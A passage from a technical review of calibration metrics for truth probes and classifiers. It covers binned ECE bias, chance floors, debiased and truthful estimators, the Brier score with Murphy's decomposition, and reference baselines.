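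Binning also lowers the measured ECE when underconfidence and overconfidence cancel within a bin. With unlimited data, the chance floor would disappear but this cancellation would remain, so the binned ECE could not exceed the true ECE, which compares the stated probability with the actual frequency at each score.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, proves the inequality for a related problem. His predictors output a whole probability distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. If the predictor is calibrated, the actual outcomes fall evenly across the predicted percentiles. Kipnis measures miscalibration as the total distance between the actual density q(v) of these percentiles and the even density of 1. Each bin contributes |∫(q(v) − 1)dv|, taken over the bin. The absolute value of an integral is never larger than the integral of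 the absolute value, so

binned ECE ≤ true ECE.

His example is a density that swings above and below 1 fifty times across the scale, with a true ECE of 0.127. With ten bins, each would contain exactly five full swings, so the binned ECE would be 0. It would still be 0 with 100 bins, because each bin would run exactly from a peak to a trough or from a trough to a peak. With 303 bins it would be about 0.12.

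Kipnis also quantifies the trade-off in choosing the number of bins. For small errors, the strength of the evidence is about nε²/√(2N), where n is the number of test cases, ε is the binned error and N is the number of bins, so it falls as bins are added. He calculates that with 5,000 test cases, an error of 0.127, and false alarm and miss rates that add up to 10%, reliable detection is possible with at most 303 bins. The trade-off also applies to truth probes, but the 303-bin limit does not, because a probe's outcomes are only true or false and a calibrated probe's scores are not evenly spread.

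Kumar and colleagues prove the inequality for true-or-false labels. For any set of bins, they also construct a predictor with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. Its scores are too low in half of each bin and too high in the other half. No amount of data can rule out such a case unless one assumes that the frequency of true items changes smoothly with the score.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives two bounds under such an assumption. The hidden error is at most the width of the widest bin times the fastest rate at which the calibration gap can change with the score. For example, if the gap changes by at most 0.05 for every 0.1 of score, bins 0.1 wide can hide an error of at most 0.05. The expected excess due to chance is at most a constant times √(N/n). For equal-width bins and a given n, the first bound is proportional to 1/N and the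 second to √N, so both shrink at the same rate if N grows with the cube root of n. This is a justification for the cube-root rule that Kong and colleagues tried. The first bound is weaker with equal-mass bins, which can be very wide where scores are sparse.

On real data the two errors act together, so when ECE rises with more bins, the cause may be miscalibration that the wider bins hid, or the larger ECE that chance alone produces.

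### Simulations with a known true error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined effect. Nobody knows the true calibration error on real data, so they built similar artificial data with a known error. They started from the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network architectures and three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence scores and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from these curves at each sample size and compared the average estimate with the true error. They used 15 bins and the root-mean-square version of the ECE.

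Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. The classifiers gave most images a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most images in the top bin and only a few in the others, where the estimates were poor. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the scores were less skewed.

The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Even with 5,000 items, the standard estimate for such a model could be off by 2 percentage points. With 200 items, an estimate of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

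Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a calibration error must be for a test to detect it, allowing a 5% chance of wrongly calling a calibrated model miscalibrated. With fewer than 500 items, the true error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 items. This held for both the standard ECE and their own variant, the monotonic sweep, although the sweep missed fewer miscalibrated models.

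In a further test, they used each measure to choose between three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The standard ECE picked the method with the lowest true error, as estimated from fitted curves, for three classifiers. The sweep did so for seven, including the same three. Ten related classifiers are a small sample, and the comparison may favor the sweep because the fitted curves always rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes.

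The upward bias at good calibration and its slow decline with sample size apply to truth probes, as to any probabilities, because they follow from the arithmetic of absolute or squared gaps. The exact figures do not apply, because Roelofs and colleagues studied confidence in the chosen label, which clustered near 1, whereas a probe's probability of "true" can cluster at both ends of the scale. Roelofs and colleagues leave less skewed scores, binary classification and the ordinary absolute-gap ECE to future work.

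The advantage of equal-mass bins may not carry over to the absolute-gap ECE either. Suppose a calibrated probe gives 900 of 1,000 items scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and spreads the other 100 evenly below 0.9. Calculating the floor with ten bins gives:

| Version of ECE | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Absolute gap | 0.015 | 0.018 |

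Squaring gives great weight to the large random gaps in sparsely filled bins, and equal-mass binning avoids such bins. With absolute gaps, sparse bins matter less, and dividing the crowded region into nine bins instead of one adds more noise than avoiding sparse bins removes. The paper on simulators, which used absolute gaps, likewise found systematically higher floors with equal-mass bins, so it used equal-width ones. Equal-mass bins may still be better for a miscalibrated probe, because they can reveal errors that a single crowded bin would hide.

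The detection limits also depend on the simulation's assumptions that scores are evenly spread and the model is overconfident at every score. A simpler check, comparing the mean probability with the share of true items, detects that kind of error with less data. For evenly spread scores, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.41/√n, so a consistent shift of 0.02 would be about two standard errors with 2,000 items and five with 10,000. This check cannot detect errors that change sign along the scale, so the ECE is needed for those.

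### Estimators that reduce the bias

For the squared version of the error, a correction comes from weather forecasting, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it in 2012. It subtracts the estimated noise from each squared gap:

debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b/n) [(t_b − x_b)² − t_b(1 − t_b)/(n_b − 1)].

If a bin has 100 items with a mean probability of 0.70 and 64 of them are true, the squared gap is 0.0036, and subtracting the noise term of 0.0023 leaves 0.0013. If 68 are true, the squared gap is 0.0004 and the noise term is 0.0022, so the result is −0.0018. Negative values cancel positive ones in other bins, so a calibrated probe scores about 0 on average, though its total can be slightly negative.

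Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of items needed to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only with the square root of that number for the debiased one. They also tested both estimates on an image classifier. With 100 bins, the debiased estimate was much closer to the value from the full data. With ten bins, the results were mixed, although the correction prevented very bad estimates. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) also found the debiased estimate closer to the truth on synthetic data with a true error of 0.

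The absolute-gap ECE has no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues propose an approximation. The evaluator adds random noise to the observed share of true items in each bin, measures how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracts that rise from the original ECE. This worked well in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it a heuristic. For a calibrated probe, it removes only part of the ECE that chance produces. The added noise is as large as the noise already present, so it multiplies the expected gap by √2. With 1,000 evenly spread scores and ten bins, the ECE would rise from 0.031 to 0.044, and subtracting that rise of 0.013 from the original ECE leaves 0.018.

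In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid the absolute value. They fit a recalibration curve on part of the data and use it only to predict whether the probe is too low or too high at each score. On the remaining items, they average y − p where the curve predicts that the probe is too low, and p − y where it predicts that the probe is too high. Because the sign comes from other items, chance errors can cancel, and a calibrated probe scores 0 on average. Wrong signs lower the estimate, so on average it is at most the true ECE. *V-ECE* also proves that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. On test problems with a known error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class predictions.

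The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues keeps the ordinary formula but uses the data to choose the number of equal-mass bins. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until the share of true items falls from any bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number of bins. A higher score should mean a higher chance of truth, so a fall probably means that the bins have become too small. In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep had less bias on average than the debiased estimator. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, because the sweep chose too many bins. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used the sweep to measure the calibration of 30 language models' confidence in their answers.

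The sweep can miss a large calibration error in a truth probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated statements, which suggests that a higher score can sometimes mean a lower chance of truth. Suppose a probe gives 0.1 to half the items, of which 80% are true, and 0.9 to the other half, of which 20% are true. With two bins, the share of true items falls from the first bin to the second, so the sweep uses only one. In that single bin, the mean probability and the share of true items are both 0.5, so the measured error is 0, although each probability differs from the share of true items in its half by 0.7. An evaluator should therefore check the calibration curve or the AUROC before using the sweep on a new kind of statement.

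Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, has no bins. At each point on the scale, it takes a weighted average of the errors y − p, giving the most weight to items with nearby scores. It then averages the absolute values of these results over the scale. The weights follow a normal curve that reflects at 0 and 1, so no weight falls outside the scale. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the curve's width is set equal to the smooth ECE itself, which a computer finds by repeated search. A badly calibrated probe thus gets more smoothing than a well calibrated one.

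Smooth ECE does not depend on bin edges, but chance still affects it because it takes absolute values. For a calibrated probe with 1,000 evenly spread scores, a rough calculation gives a smooth ECE of about 0.03, much the same as ordinary ECE with ten bins. Berta and colleagues also point out that smooth ECE measures a smoothed quantity and is not a bound on ordinary ECE, so the two values are not interchangeable. However, *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) found that a smoothed calibration curve, drawn with a fixed width of 0.1, mostly agreed with the binned one. Computing time and memory can limit the use of smooth ECE on very large test sets. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plotted it for a sample of 5,000 items to save memory.

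### Simulating the floor for a particular probe

An evaluator does not need evenly spread scores or a normal approximation to find the chance floor. A short simulation gives it for any probe and any way of binning:

1. Keep the probe's probabilities and discard the real labels.
2. For each item, draw a new label that is true with the probability the probe gave it.
3. Compute the ECE with the same bins and the same rule for ties as before.
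4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The labels are simulated as if the probe were perfectly calibrated, so the ECEs computed from them are due to chance alone. The average of these ECEs is the floor. If fewer than 5% of them are as large as the ECE with the real labels, miscalibration is a better explanation for the real ECE than chance. The same procedure works for the root-mean-square version, the sweep and smooth ECE.

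Suppose the measured ECE is 0.04 on 1,000 evenly spread scores. The simulated ECEs would average about 0.031, and about one in eight would reach 0.04, so the measured value is weak evidence of miscalibration. On 5,700 items, an ECE of 0.04 would be about three times the simulated average, and practically none of the simulated ECEs would be as large.

A probe can be miscalibrated even if its ECE falls within the simulated range. With 300 items, the range extends to about 0.08, so it can include errors large enough to matter in use. The comparison also misses miscalibration that cancels out within bins, because this does not raise the probe's measured ECE.

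### Several answers to one question

These calculations all assume that items are independent. Test sets for truth probes often break this assumption, for example when a researcher samples ten answers to each question and scores them all. If the model has learned something false about the subject, most of its answers to that question will be wrong, and the probe may give them similar scores.

In the extreme case, all ten answers to a question have the same label and the same score, so a test set of 1,000 answers to 100 questions holds no more information than 100 items. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, the floor is 0.099. Simulating a separate label for each answer would give a floor of 0.031, and a calibrated probe would look badly miscalibrated. One remedy is to pick one answer per question at random, compare the ECE with its simulated floor, and repeat with other random picks.

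Dependence between labels can also lower the expected calibration error that chance alone produces. In Bao and colleagues' MMLU test set, for example, each question has one correct and one wrong answer. When both answers fall in the same bin, exactly one of them is true, so the share of true answers in the bin varies less than it would with independent labels.

To estimate how uncertain an ECE is, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recompute the ECE, and repeat. Kumar and colleagues did this 1,000 times, drawing single images, to obtain 90% intervals. When several answers share a question, the evaluator should draw whole questions with all their answers, so that the new test sets have the same dependence as the original. The same applies to any other grouping. For example, one of the test sets that Moore and colleagues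 used has 504 reading-comprehension questions, about 6.5 per passage on average, so the evaluator should draw whole passages.

The bootstrap measures the spread of the ECE but does not remove its bias. Each resampled test set adds sampling noise to the noise already in the original, so the bootstrapped ECEs are too high on average. For a calibrated probe with 1,000 independent, evenly spread items and ten bins, they average about 0.044, compared with 0.031 for the original test sets and a true ECE of 0. An interval taken directly from these values can therefore lie entirely above the true ECE. When comparing two probes, the evaluator should resample the same questions for both and take the difference between their ECEs, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. If the probes' scores are distributed differently, chance alone still produces different ECEs for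 them, and each probe needs its own simulation.

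## The Brier score and what it measures that calibration error does not

ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions. The Brier score needs no groups, because it compares each probability with its own label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 contributes a squared error of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. His original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "true" and "false", so it is twice the modern one. A published value that looks too high may follow the older definition.

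In the example with 20 statements, the bin at 0.05 holds one true statement, with a squared error of 0.9025, and four false ones, with a squared error of 0.0025 each. The squared errors over all four bins add up to 4.325, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.21625.

### Why the real probability scores best

Suppose a statement is true with probability q and the probe outputs p. The expected score is

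E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the probe's output, and it is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected Brier score is therefore lowest only when the probe's output equals the real probability. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

Since a statement is either true or false, we interpret q for a truth probe as the share of true statements among all those in the population that would give the probe the same activations. This is the best probability anyone could give from those activations alone.

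Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, works through the case q = 0.7. An output of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.9 and 0.5 both have 0.25, so overstating and understating q by the same amount raise the expected score equally. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that this increase is small. An error of ε adds only ε², so a probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01.

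The Brier score needs the squaring because the expected absolute difference between p and the label is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless q is exactly 0.5. That expected difference is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. With q = 0.7, it is 0.42 for an output of 0.7 and 0.30 for an output of 1. ECE with one statement per bin is the average absolute difference, so it favors a probe that rounds every probability to 0 or 1.

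### A perfect calibration error with no information

A probe that always outputs the base rate has an ECE of about 0, although it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. With a base rate of 60%, its Brier score is 0.24. Kissling and colleagues report the Brier score alongside equal-mass calibration error because a classifier that guesses between two answers and always outputs 50% would have a calibration error of 0, but the Brier score penalizes it.

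The same thing happens when an informative probe loses its information. Replacing all the probabilities in the 20-statement example with their average, 0.5, lowers the ECE from 0.125 to 0 but raises the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.25. A probe that gives every statement the same probability always has the lowest ECE possible for its average probability, provided the tied statements stay in one bin.

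### How misreporting can lower ECE

The base-rate probe is calibrated, but on a finite test set ECE can also be lower for a miscalibrated probe than for one that outputs the real probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a calibration measure truthful if outputting the real probabilities always gives the lowest expected value, a condition ECE does not meet.

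With 1,000 statements whose real probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten equal-width bins, a probe that outputs the real probabilities has an average ECE of 0.031 from chance alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 puts every statement in one bin, where more of the chance errors cancel, and its ECE averages 0.010. Even a probe that always outputs 0.52, which is miscalibrated, has a lower average ECE (0.021) than the probe that outputs the real probabilities.

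Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, for bins with fixed edges, replacing all the predictions with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the labels are. The same holds for several measures that use no bins.

A researcher who picks the layer or weight penalty that gives the lowest ECE may pass over a more informative probe for one whose scores bunch together.

The constant probe gives every statement the same score, so its ECE with equal-mass bins depends on how the evaluator handles ties. If the evaluator splits the tied statements at random into ten bins, chance errors no longer cancel across the whole test set, and the ECE averages 0.039, which is worse than 0.031. If the evaluator keeps ties together, the ECE returns to 0.010. Keeping ties together makes the ECE reproducible, but it also favors probes that repeat the same score.

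Even with random splitting, equal-mass ECE is not truthful, meaning that a probe can sometimes lower its expected ECE by outputting something other than the real probability. Suppose every statement has a 0.95 probability of being true and each bin holds ten statements. Outputting 0.95 gives an expected ECE of 0.060, while outputting 1 gives 0.050, because the most common result is a bin with ten true statements. With 100 statements per bin, outputting 1 no longer lowers the expected ECE.

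Squaring the gaps solves the problem. For the statements in any one bin,

E[(Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ))²] = (Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ))² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The first term is 0 for a probe that outputs the real probabilities. The second term, summed over all bins, is the same however the statements are grouped, so regrouping them gains nothing. Hartline and colleagues conclude that squared calibration error with equal-mass bins is truthful if the evaluator breaks ties at random, but this guarantee does not cover its square root.

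This works with the usual weights only if the bins hold equal numbers of statements. The standard formula divides each bin's squared sum by the bin's size, which favors large bins. With ten equal-width bins, the constant 0.5 would have an expected squared calibration error of 0.00017 on the 1,000 statements, compared with 0.0017 for the real probabilities.

Hartline and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no choice of bin number, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It cuts the scale from 0 to 1 at a random point, sums the errors on each side, squares the two sums and adds them, divides by n², and averages over all possible cuts. They compare measures on just two statements, with real probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The table takes its middle two rows from their paper and adds ECE with one group per distinct score and the Brier score:

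| Measure | Expected value, real probabilities | Expected value, constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.234 | 0.188 |
| ATB | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.250 |

The smooth calibration error is the largest average error that any slowly changing weighting of the scores can produce. The constant probe does better on it, as on ECE, while the two probes tie on ATB. The probe that reports the real probabilities does strictly better on ATB only when the test statements are a random draw from a population. The Brier score separates the two probes even here, but Hartline and colleagues do not count it as a calibration measure, because a calibrated probe's Brier score need not approach 0 as the test set grows.

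*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to more than two classes and to any binning rule that ignores the labels. The proof does not cover the monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues, which uses the labels to choose the number of bins. Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful measures rank models more consistently. They took checkpoints of one small image classifier, trained on different parts of the CIFAR-100 images, and computed calibration error with 5 bins and with 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relation between calibration and predictive quality under the usual ECE on confidence, but not under the truthful measures.

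This stability also has a less flattering explanation. For a calibrated probe, the expected squared error with N equal-mass bins is N/n times its expected Brier score. A truthful measure therefore ranks nearly calibrated probes largely by their Brier scores, which an evaluator can compute directly.

The proof also adds up the variances of the labels, which requires the labels to be independent. The paired answers in Bao and colleagues' MMLU test set are not. If the file lists each pair together and the sorting routine leaves ties in place, a constant prediction of 0.5 produces ten bins of 285 complete pairs. Half the answers in each bin are true, so the calibration error is exactly 0, squared or not. The Brier score is still 0.25, and it remains proper without independence because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential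 Prediction* (2026) addresses dependence for forecasts made one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast. Its strict definition requires truthfulness for every joint distribution of the outcomes, and it defines weaker, approximate versions for independent outcomes.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines calibration with other qualities, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them. His method groups the statements by score. Group k has n_k statements, all with score p_k, and a share t_k of them is true. The share of true statements in the whole test set is t.

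Within one group, the algebra is the same as in the proof of propriety, with t_k in place of q. The average squared error is (p_k − t_k)² + t_k(1 − t_k), and averaging over groups gives

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − t_k)² + Σ (n_k/n) t_k(1 − t_k).

The last sum is the average variance of the labels within groups. Since the total variance t(1 − t) equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them,

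Σ (n_k/n) t_k(1 − t_k) = t(1 − t) − Σ (n_k/n)(t_k − t)².

Substituting this gives Murphy's decomposition:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − t_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(t_k − t)² + t(1 − t)
= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of true statements among statements given that probability. Despite its name, reliability is better when it is lower, and 0 means perfect calibration on the test set. Reliability is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error.

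Resolution measures how far the share of true statements in each group lies from the overall share. It is high when some scores go with mostly true statements and others with mostly false ones, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities. It is 0 for a probe that gives every statement the same score.

Uncertainty depends only on the labels. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the statements are true, and no probe can change it.

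For the 20 statements, the gaps are 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, so reliability is 0.01625. The true shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 differ from 0.5 by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so resolution is 0.05. With an uncertainty of 0.25,

0.01625 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.21625.

Replacing each probability with its group's true share would bring reliability to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. Most of the score therefore has nothing to do with calibration. To get below 0.20, the probe would have to separate true from false statements better. (The 0.20 is somewhat optimistic for new statements, since the true shares come from the same labels that the score uses.)

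A probe that gives 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one has a Brier score of 0.2401 on a test set that is half true. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 of a probe that always gives 0.5. But the first probe has a reliability of 0.2401 and a resolution of 0.25, the maximum, while the constant probe has 0 for both.

### When scores in a bin differ

Murphy's identity is exact only if all scores within a group are equal. A probe's scores rarely repeat, so evaluators group them into bins and replace p_k with the bin's mean score x_b. The three terms then don't add up to the Brier score. Like many papers, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) still uses an equals sign when it writes the identity with bin averages.

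Stephenson and colleagues (2008) supplied the missing terms. In each bin, the average squared error also includes the variance of the scores and their covariance with the labels, so

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C,

where V is the average variance of the scores within bins and C is the average covariance between scores and labels within bins. V raises the Brier score because the scores vary around the bin's mean. C lowers it if, inside a bin, the higher scores go to the statements that are more often true.

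If we merge the example's four groups into two bins, the lower bin has a mean score of 0.175 and a true share of 0.3, and the upper bin has a mean score of 0.825 and a true share of 0.7. Reliability is then 0.015625 and resolution is 0.04, so the three terms add up to 0.225625, which is 0.009375 higher than the actual Brier score. V is 0.015625 and C is 0.0125, so adding V − 2C = −0.009375 corrects the difference.

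| Number of bins | Reliability | Resolution | Sum of Murphy's three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.04 | 0.2256 |
| 4 | 0.01625 | 0.05 | 0.21625 |
| 20 | 0.21625 | 0.25 | 0.21625 |

The Brier score is 0.21625 in every row. With 20 bins of one statement each, the identity is again exact but useless, because for any probe reliability equals the Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty.

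### How ECE and the Brier score are related

With the same bins, ECE is the weighted average of the absolute gaps, and reliability is the weighted average of their squares. The difference between an average square and a squared average is a variance, which cannot be negative, so

ECE² ≤ reliability.

For the 20 statements in four bins, ECE² is 0.015625 and reliability is 0.01625. With two bins, ECE² and reliability are equal because both gaps are 0.125. No gap can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger, and reliability is at most ECE. An ECE of 0.125 can therefore occur with any reliability from about 0.0156 to 0.125, depending on whether the error is spread evenly across the bins or concentrated in a few.

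The Brier score also sets an upper bound on ECE. For any choice of bins, ECE is at most the average absolute difference between probability and label, which is at most the square root of the Brier score. A Brier score of 0.01 thus guarantees an ECE of 0.1 or less. The bound is weak at the scores that probes get on harder questions. A Brier score of 0.16 guarantees only an ECE of 0.4 or less.

Four invented probes show how freely the two can vary below that limit. All four are tested on the same 100 statements, half of which are true. Probes A, B and D each give one score to 50 statements and another to the remaining 50, while probe C scores every statement 0.5.

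| Probe | Scores | Share true at each score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 and 0.8 | 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0% and 100% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0% and 100% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 |

A and B have the same Brier score, but A is perfectly calibrated and B is about as badly calibrated as a probe with that score can be. B's perfect separation of true from false statements offsets its poor calibration. A and C have the same ECE, but their Brier scores differ because only A's outputs carry information about which statements are true.

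Similar cases occur in real data. Kissling and colleagues compared several ways to derive a language model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. For gemma-7b, an open-weight model from Google, they used either the probability of the top answer or its lead over the runner-up. The answers, and therefore the labels, are the same in both cases. Switching to the lead cut the equal-mass calibration error from 0.077 to 0.046, but the Brier score went from 0.133 to 0.134 because a loss of information canceled the gain in calibration.

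For the smaller gemma-2b, the lead and a measure based on the entropy of answers to rephrased questions have the same Brier score, 0.155, but their calibration errors are 0.053 and 0.150. Here the rephrasing can change the chosen answer, so the labels may differ too. When the researchers average confidence over rephrased questions, gemma-3-4b and gemma-3-12b have the same calibration error, 0.053, but the larger model has the lower Brier score, 0.084 against 0.099.

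### Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. Probe D has a much lower Brier score than probe A and is much worse calibrated. People often assume otherwise, and Hoessly lists the belief among five common misconceptions about the score. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), for example, describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it adds that the score combines accuracy and calibration. A score of 0 does imply calibration on the test set, because every probability then equals its label, but a calibrated probe can also score above 0, as probe A does.

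The claim holds in one case, when two sets of scores sort the statements into the same groups. For example, a one-to-one relabeling of the scores keeps the groups the same. The two sets then have the same resolution, so any difference in their Brier scores is a difference in reliability.

The Brier score is also poor at detecting miscalibration. Hoessly repeatedly simulated 300 outcomes with realistic medical risks, using either perfect predictions or predictions that were 0.1 too high. The middle 95% of Brier scores ran from 0.145 to 0.191 for the perfect predictions and from 0.161 to 0.196 for the biased ones, so a score of 0.175 could easily come from either. The difference between the average prediction and the share of positive outcomes detects the bias far better. Its standard error here is about 0.024, so a bias of 0.1 is about four standard errors.

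### Which numbers to report

Researchers usually report ECE and the Brier score together, and the examples support doing so. The Brier score needs no bins and penalizes both uninformative and distorted probabilities, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. ECE measures that mismatch in percentage points, although binning and chance affect the result.

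One could also replace ECE with the reliability term, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* uses as a standalone calibration measure. The term has three properties that ECE lacks. It is part of the Brier score, apart from the within-bin terms, so it shows how much of that score comes from miscalibration. With equal-mass bins and independent labels, it is truthful, and a simple correction removes most of its upward bias.

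The reliability term depends on the bins, just as ECE does. In the 20-statement example it is 0 with one bin and 0.216 with 20, and splitting a bin can never lower it. Truthfulness does not help in choosing the number of bins, because it holds for any fixed number. The term is also harder to interpret than ECE. A reliability of 0.01 looks negligible but corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1, so the evaluator should also report its square root.

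Replacing ECE with reliability would also prevent direct comparison with most earlier work, which reports ECE but not reliability. The inequality between the two gives only a range, so readers cannot calculate one from the other. Since both come from the same bins, an evaluator can report both with almost no extra work, together with the Brier score, the number of bins and the rule for ties. Publishing the individual probabilities and labels is better still, because other researchers can then compute any of these measures with their own bins.

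## Reference values for the Brier score: 0.25, the base rate and skill

A probe's Brier score means little without a baseline. The usual one is the chance baseline, which is the score of a predictor that ignores the individual statements. Several predictors fit this description, and their scores differ.

### Predictors that ignore the statements

Suppose that a share b of the statements in a test set is true and that a predictor gives every statement the same probability c. The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with c as the output and b as the real probability, so

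Brier score = (c − b)² + b(1 − b).

A probe that assigns the same probability c to every statement has a Brier score of (c − b)² + b(1 − b), where b is the base rate of true statements. If c is 0.5, every squared error is 0.25, so the score is 0.25 at any base rate. If c equals b, the first term is zero and the score is b(1 − b), which is the lowest score any constant can get and the uncertainty term of Murphy's decomposition.

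Random outputs do worse than a constant with the same average. If the outputs have mean m and variance v and are unrelated to the labels, the expected score is

(m − b)² + v + b(1 − b).

Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so their expected Brier score is 0.25 + 1/12 = 1/3. A coin flip between the outputs 0 and 1 has the same mean and a variance of 1/4, so its expected score is 0.25 + 1/4 = 0.5. Neither result depends on the base rate b, because (0.5 − b)² + b(1 − b) is always 0.25.

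| Output for every statement | Brier score, 50% true | Brier score, 10% true | ECE, 10% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Always the base rate | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Random, 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The values for random outputs are averages over large test sets.)

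A probe that carries a lot of information can also score 0.25. If a probe outputs only 0 or 1, its squared error is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct classification, so its Brier score is one minus its accuracy. At 75% accuracy, it scores 0.25, the same as a probe that always outputs 0.5. If each of its two outputs is right 75% of the time, replacing 0 with 0.25 and 1 with 0.75 lowers the score to 0.1875 without changing any classification.

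Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.29% of the answers were correct. Their support vector machine probe classified 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe classified about 67% of all the answers correctly. Rounding its probabilities to 0 and 1 would therefore give a Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

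### What "random baseline" means, and why ECE has none

Bao and colleagues compare their probes with a "random baseline" of 0.25, the score of a predictor that always outputs 0.5. Readers might take "random" to mean random probabilities, which would score 0.33. The 0.25 baseline suits most of their test sets because these were built to be half true and half false. The exception is the set of sampled trivia answers, of which 55.29% are correct, but its base-rate reference is 0.247, which is close enough to 0.25.

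The AUROC has a simpler chance level than the Brier score. Any score unrelated to the labels has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the base rate or the distribution of the scores. All five predictors in the table have this value.

The Brier score has several chance values, the lowest of which is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. A predictor that ignores the statements cannot be expected to score lower, so a score clearly below b(1 − b) is evidence that the probe's outputs carry information about individual statements.

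ECE has no value that a probe must beat to show that it is better than chance, because an uninformative predictor can have any ECE from 0 upward. A constant prediction c has an ECE of |c − b|, where b is the base rate, so always predicting the base rate gives an ECE of 0, the best possible value. The ECE that sampling noise produces is a reference value for a calibrated probe, not for an uninformative one.

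### Doubled scores and four-choice questions

Two conventions change the reference value, and a reader who misses them can mistake a bad score for a good one or the reverse.

Brier's original 1950 formula counts the errors for both outcomes, so its values are twice those of the modern formula. The scale runs from 0 to 2, a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.5, and the base-rate reference is 2b(1 − b). A published score of 0.30 in this form corresponds to 0.15 in the modern one. Someone who compared the 0.30 with 0.25 would wrongly conclude that the probe is worse than chance, because the chance value on the original scale is 0.5.

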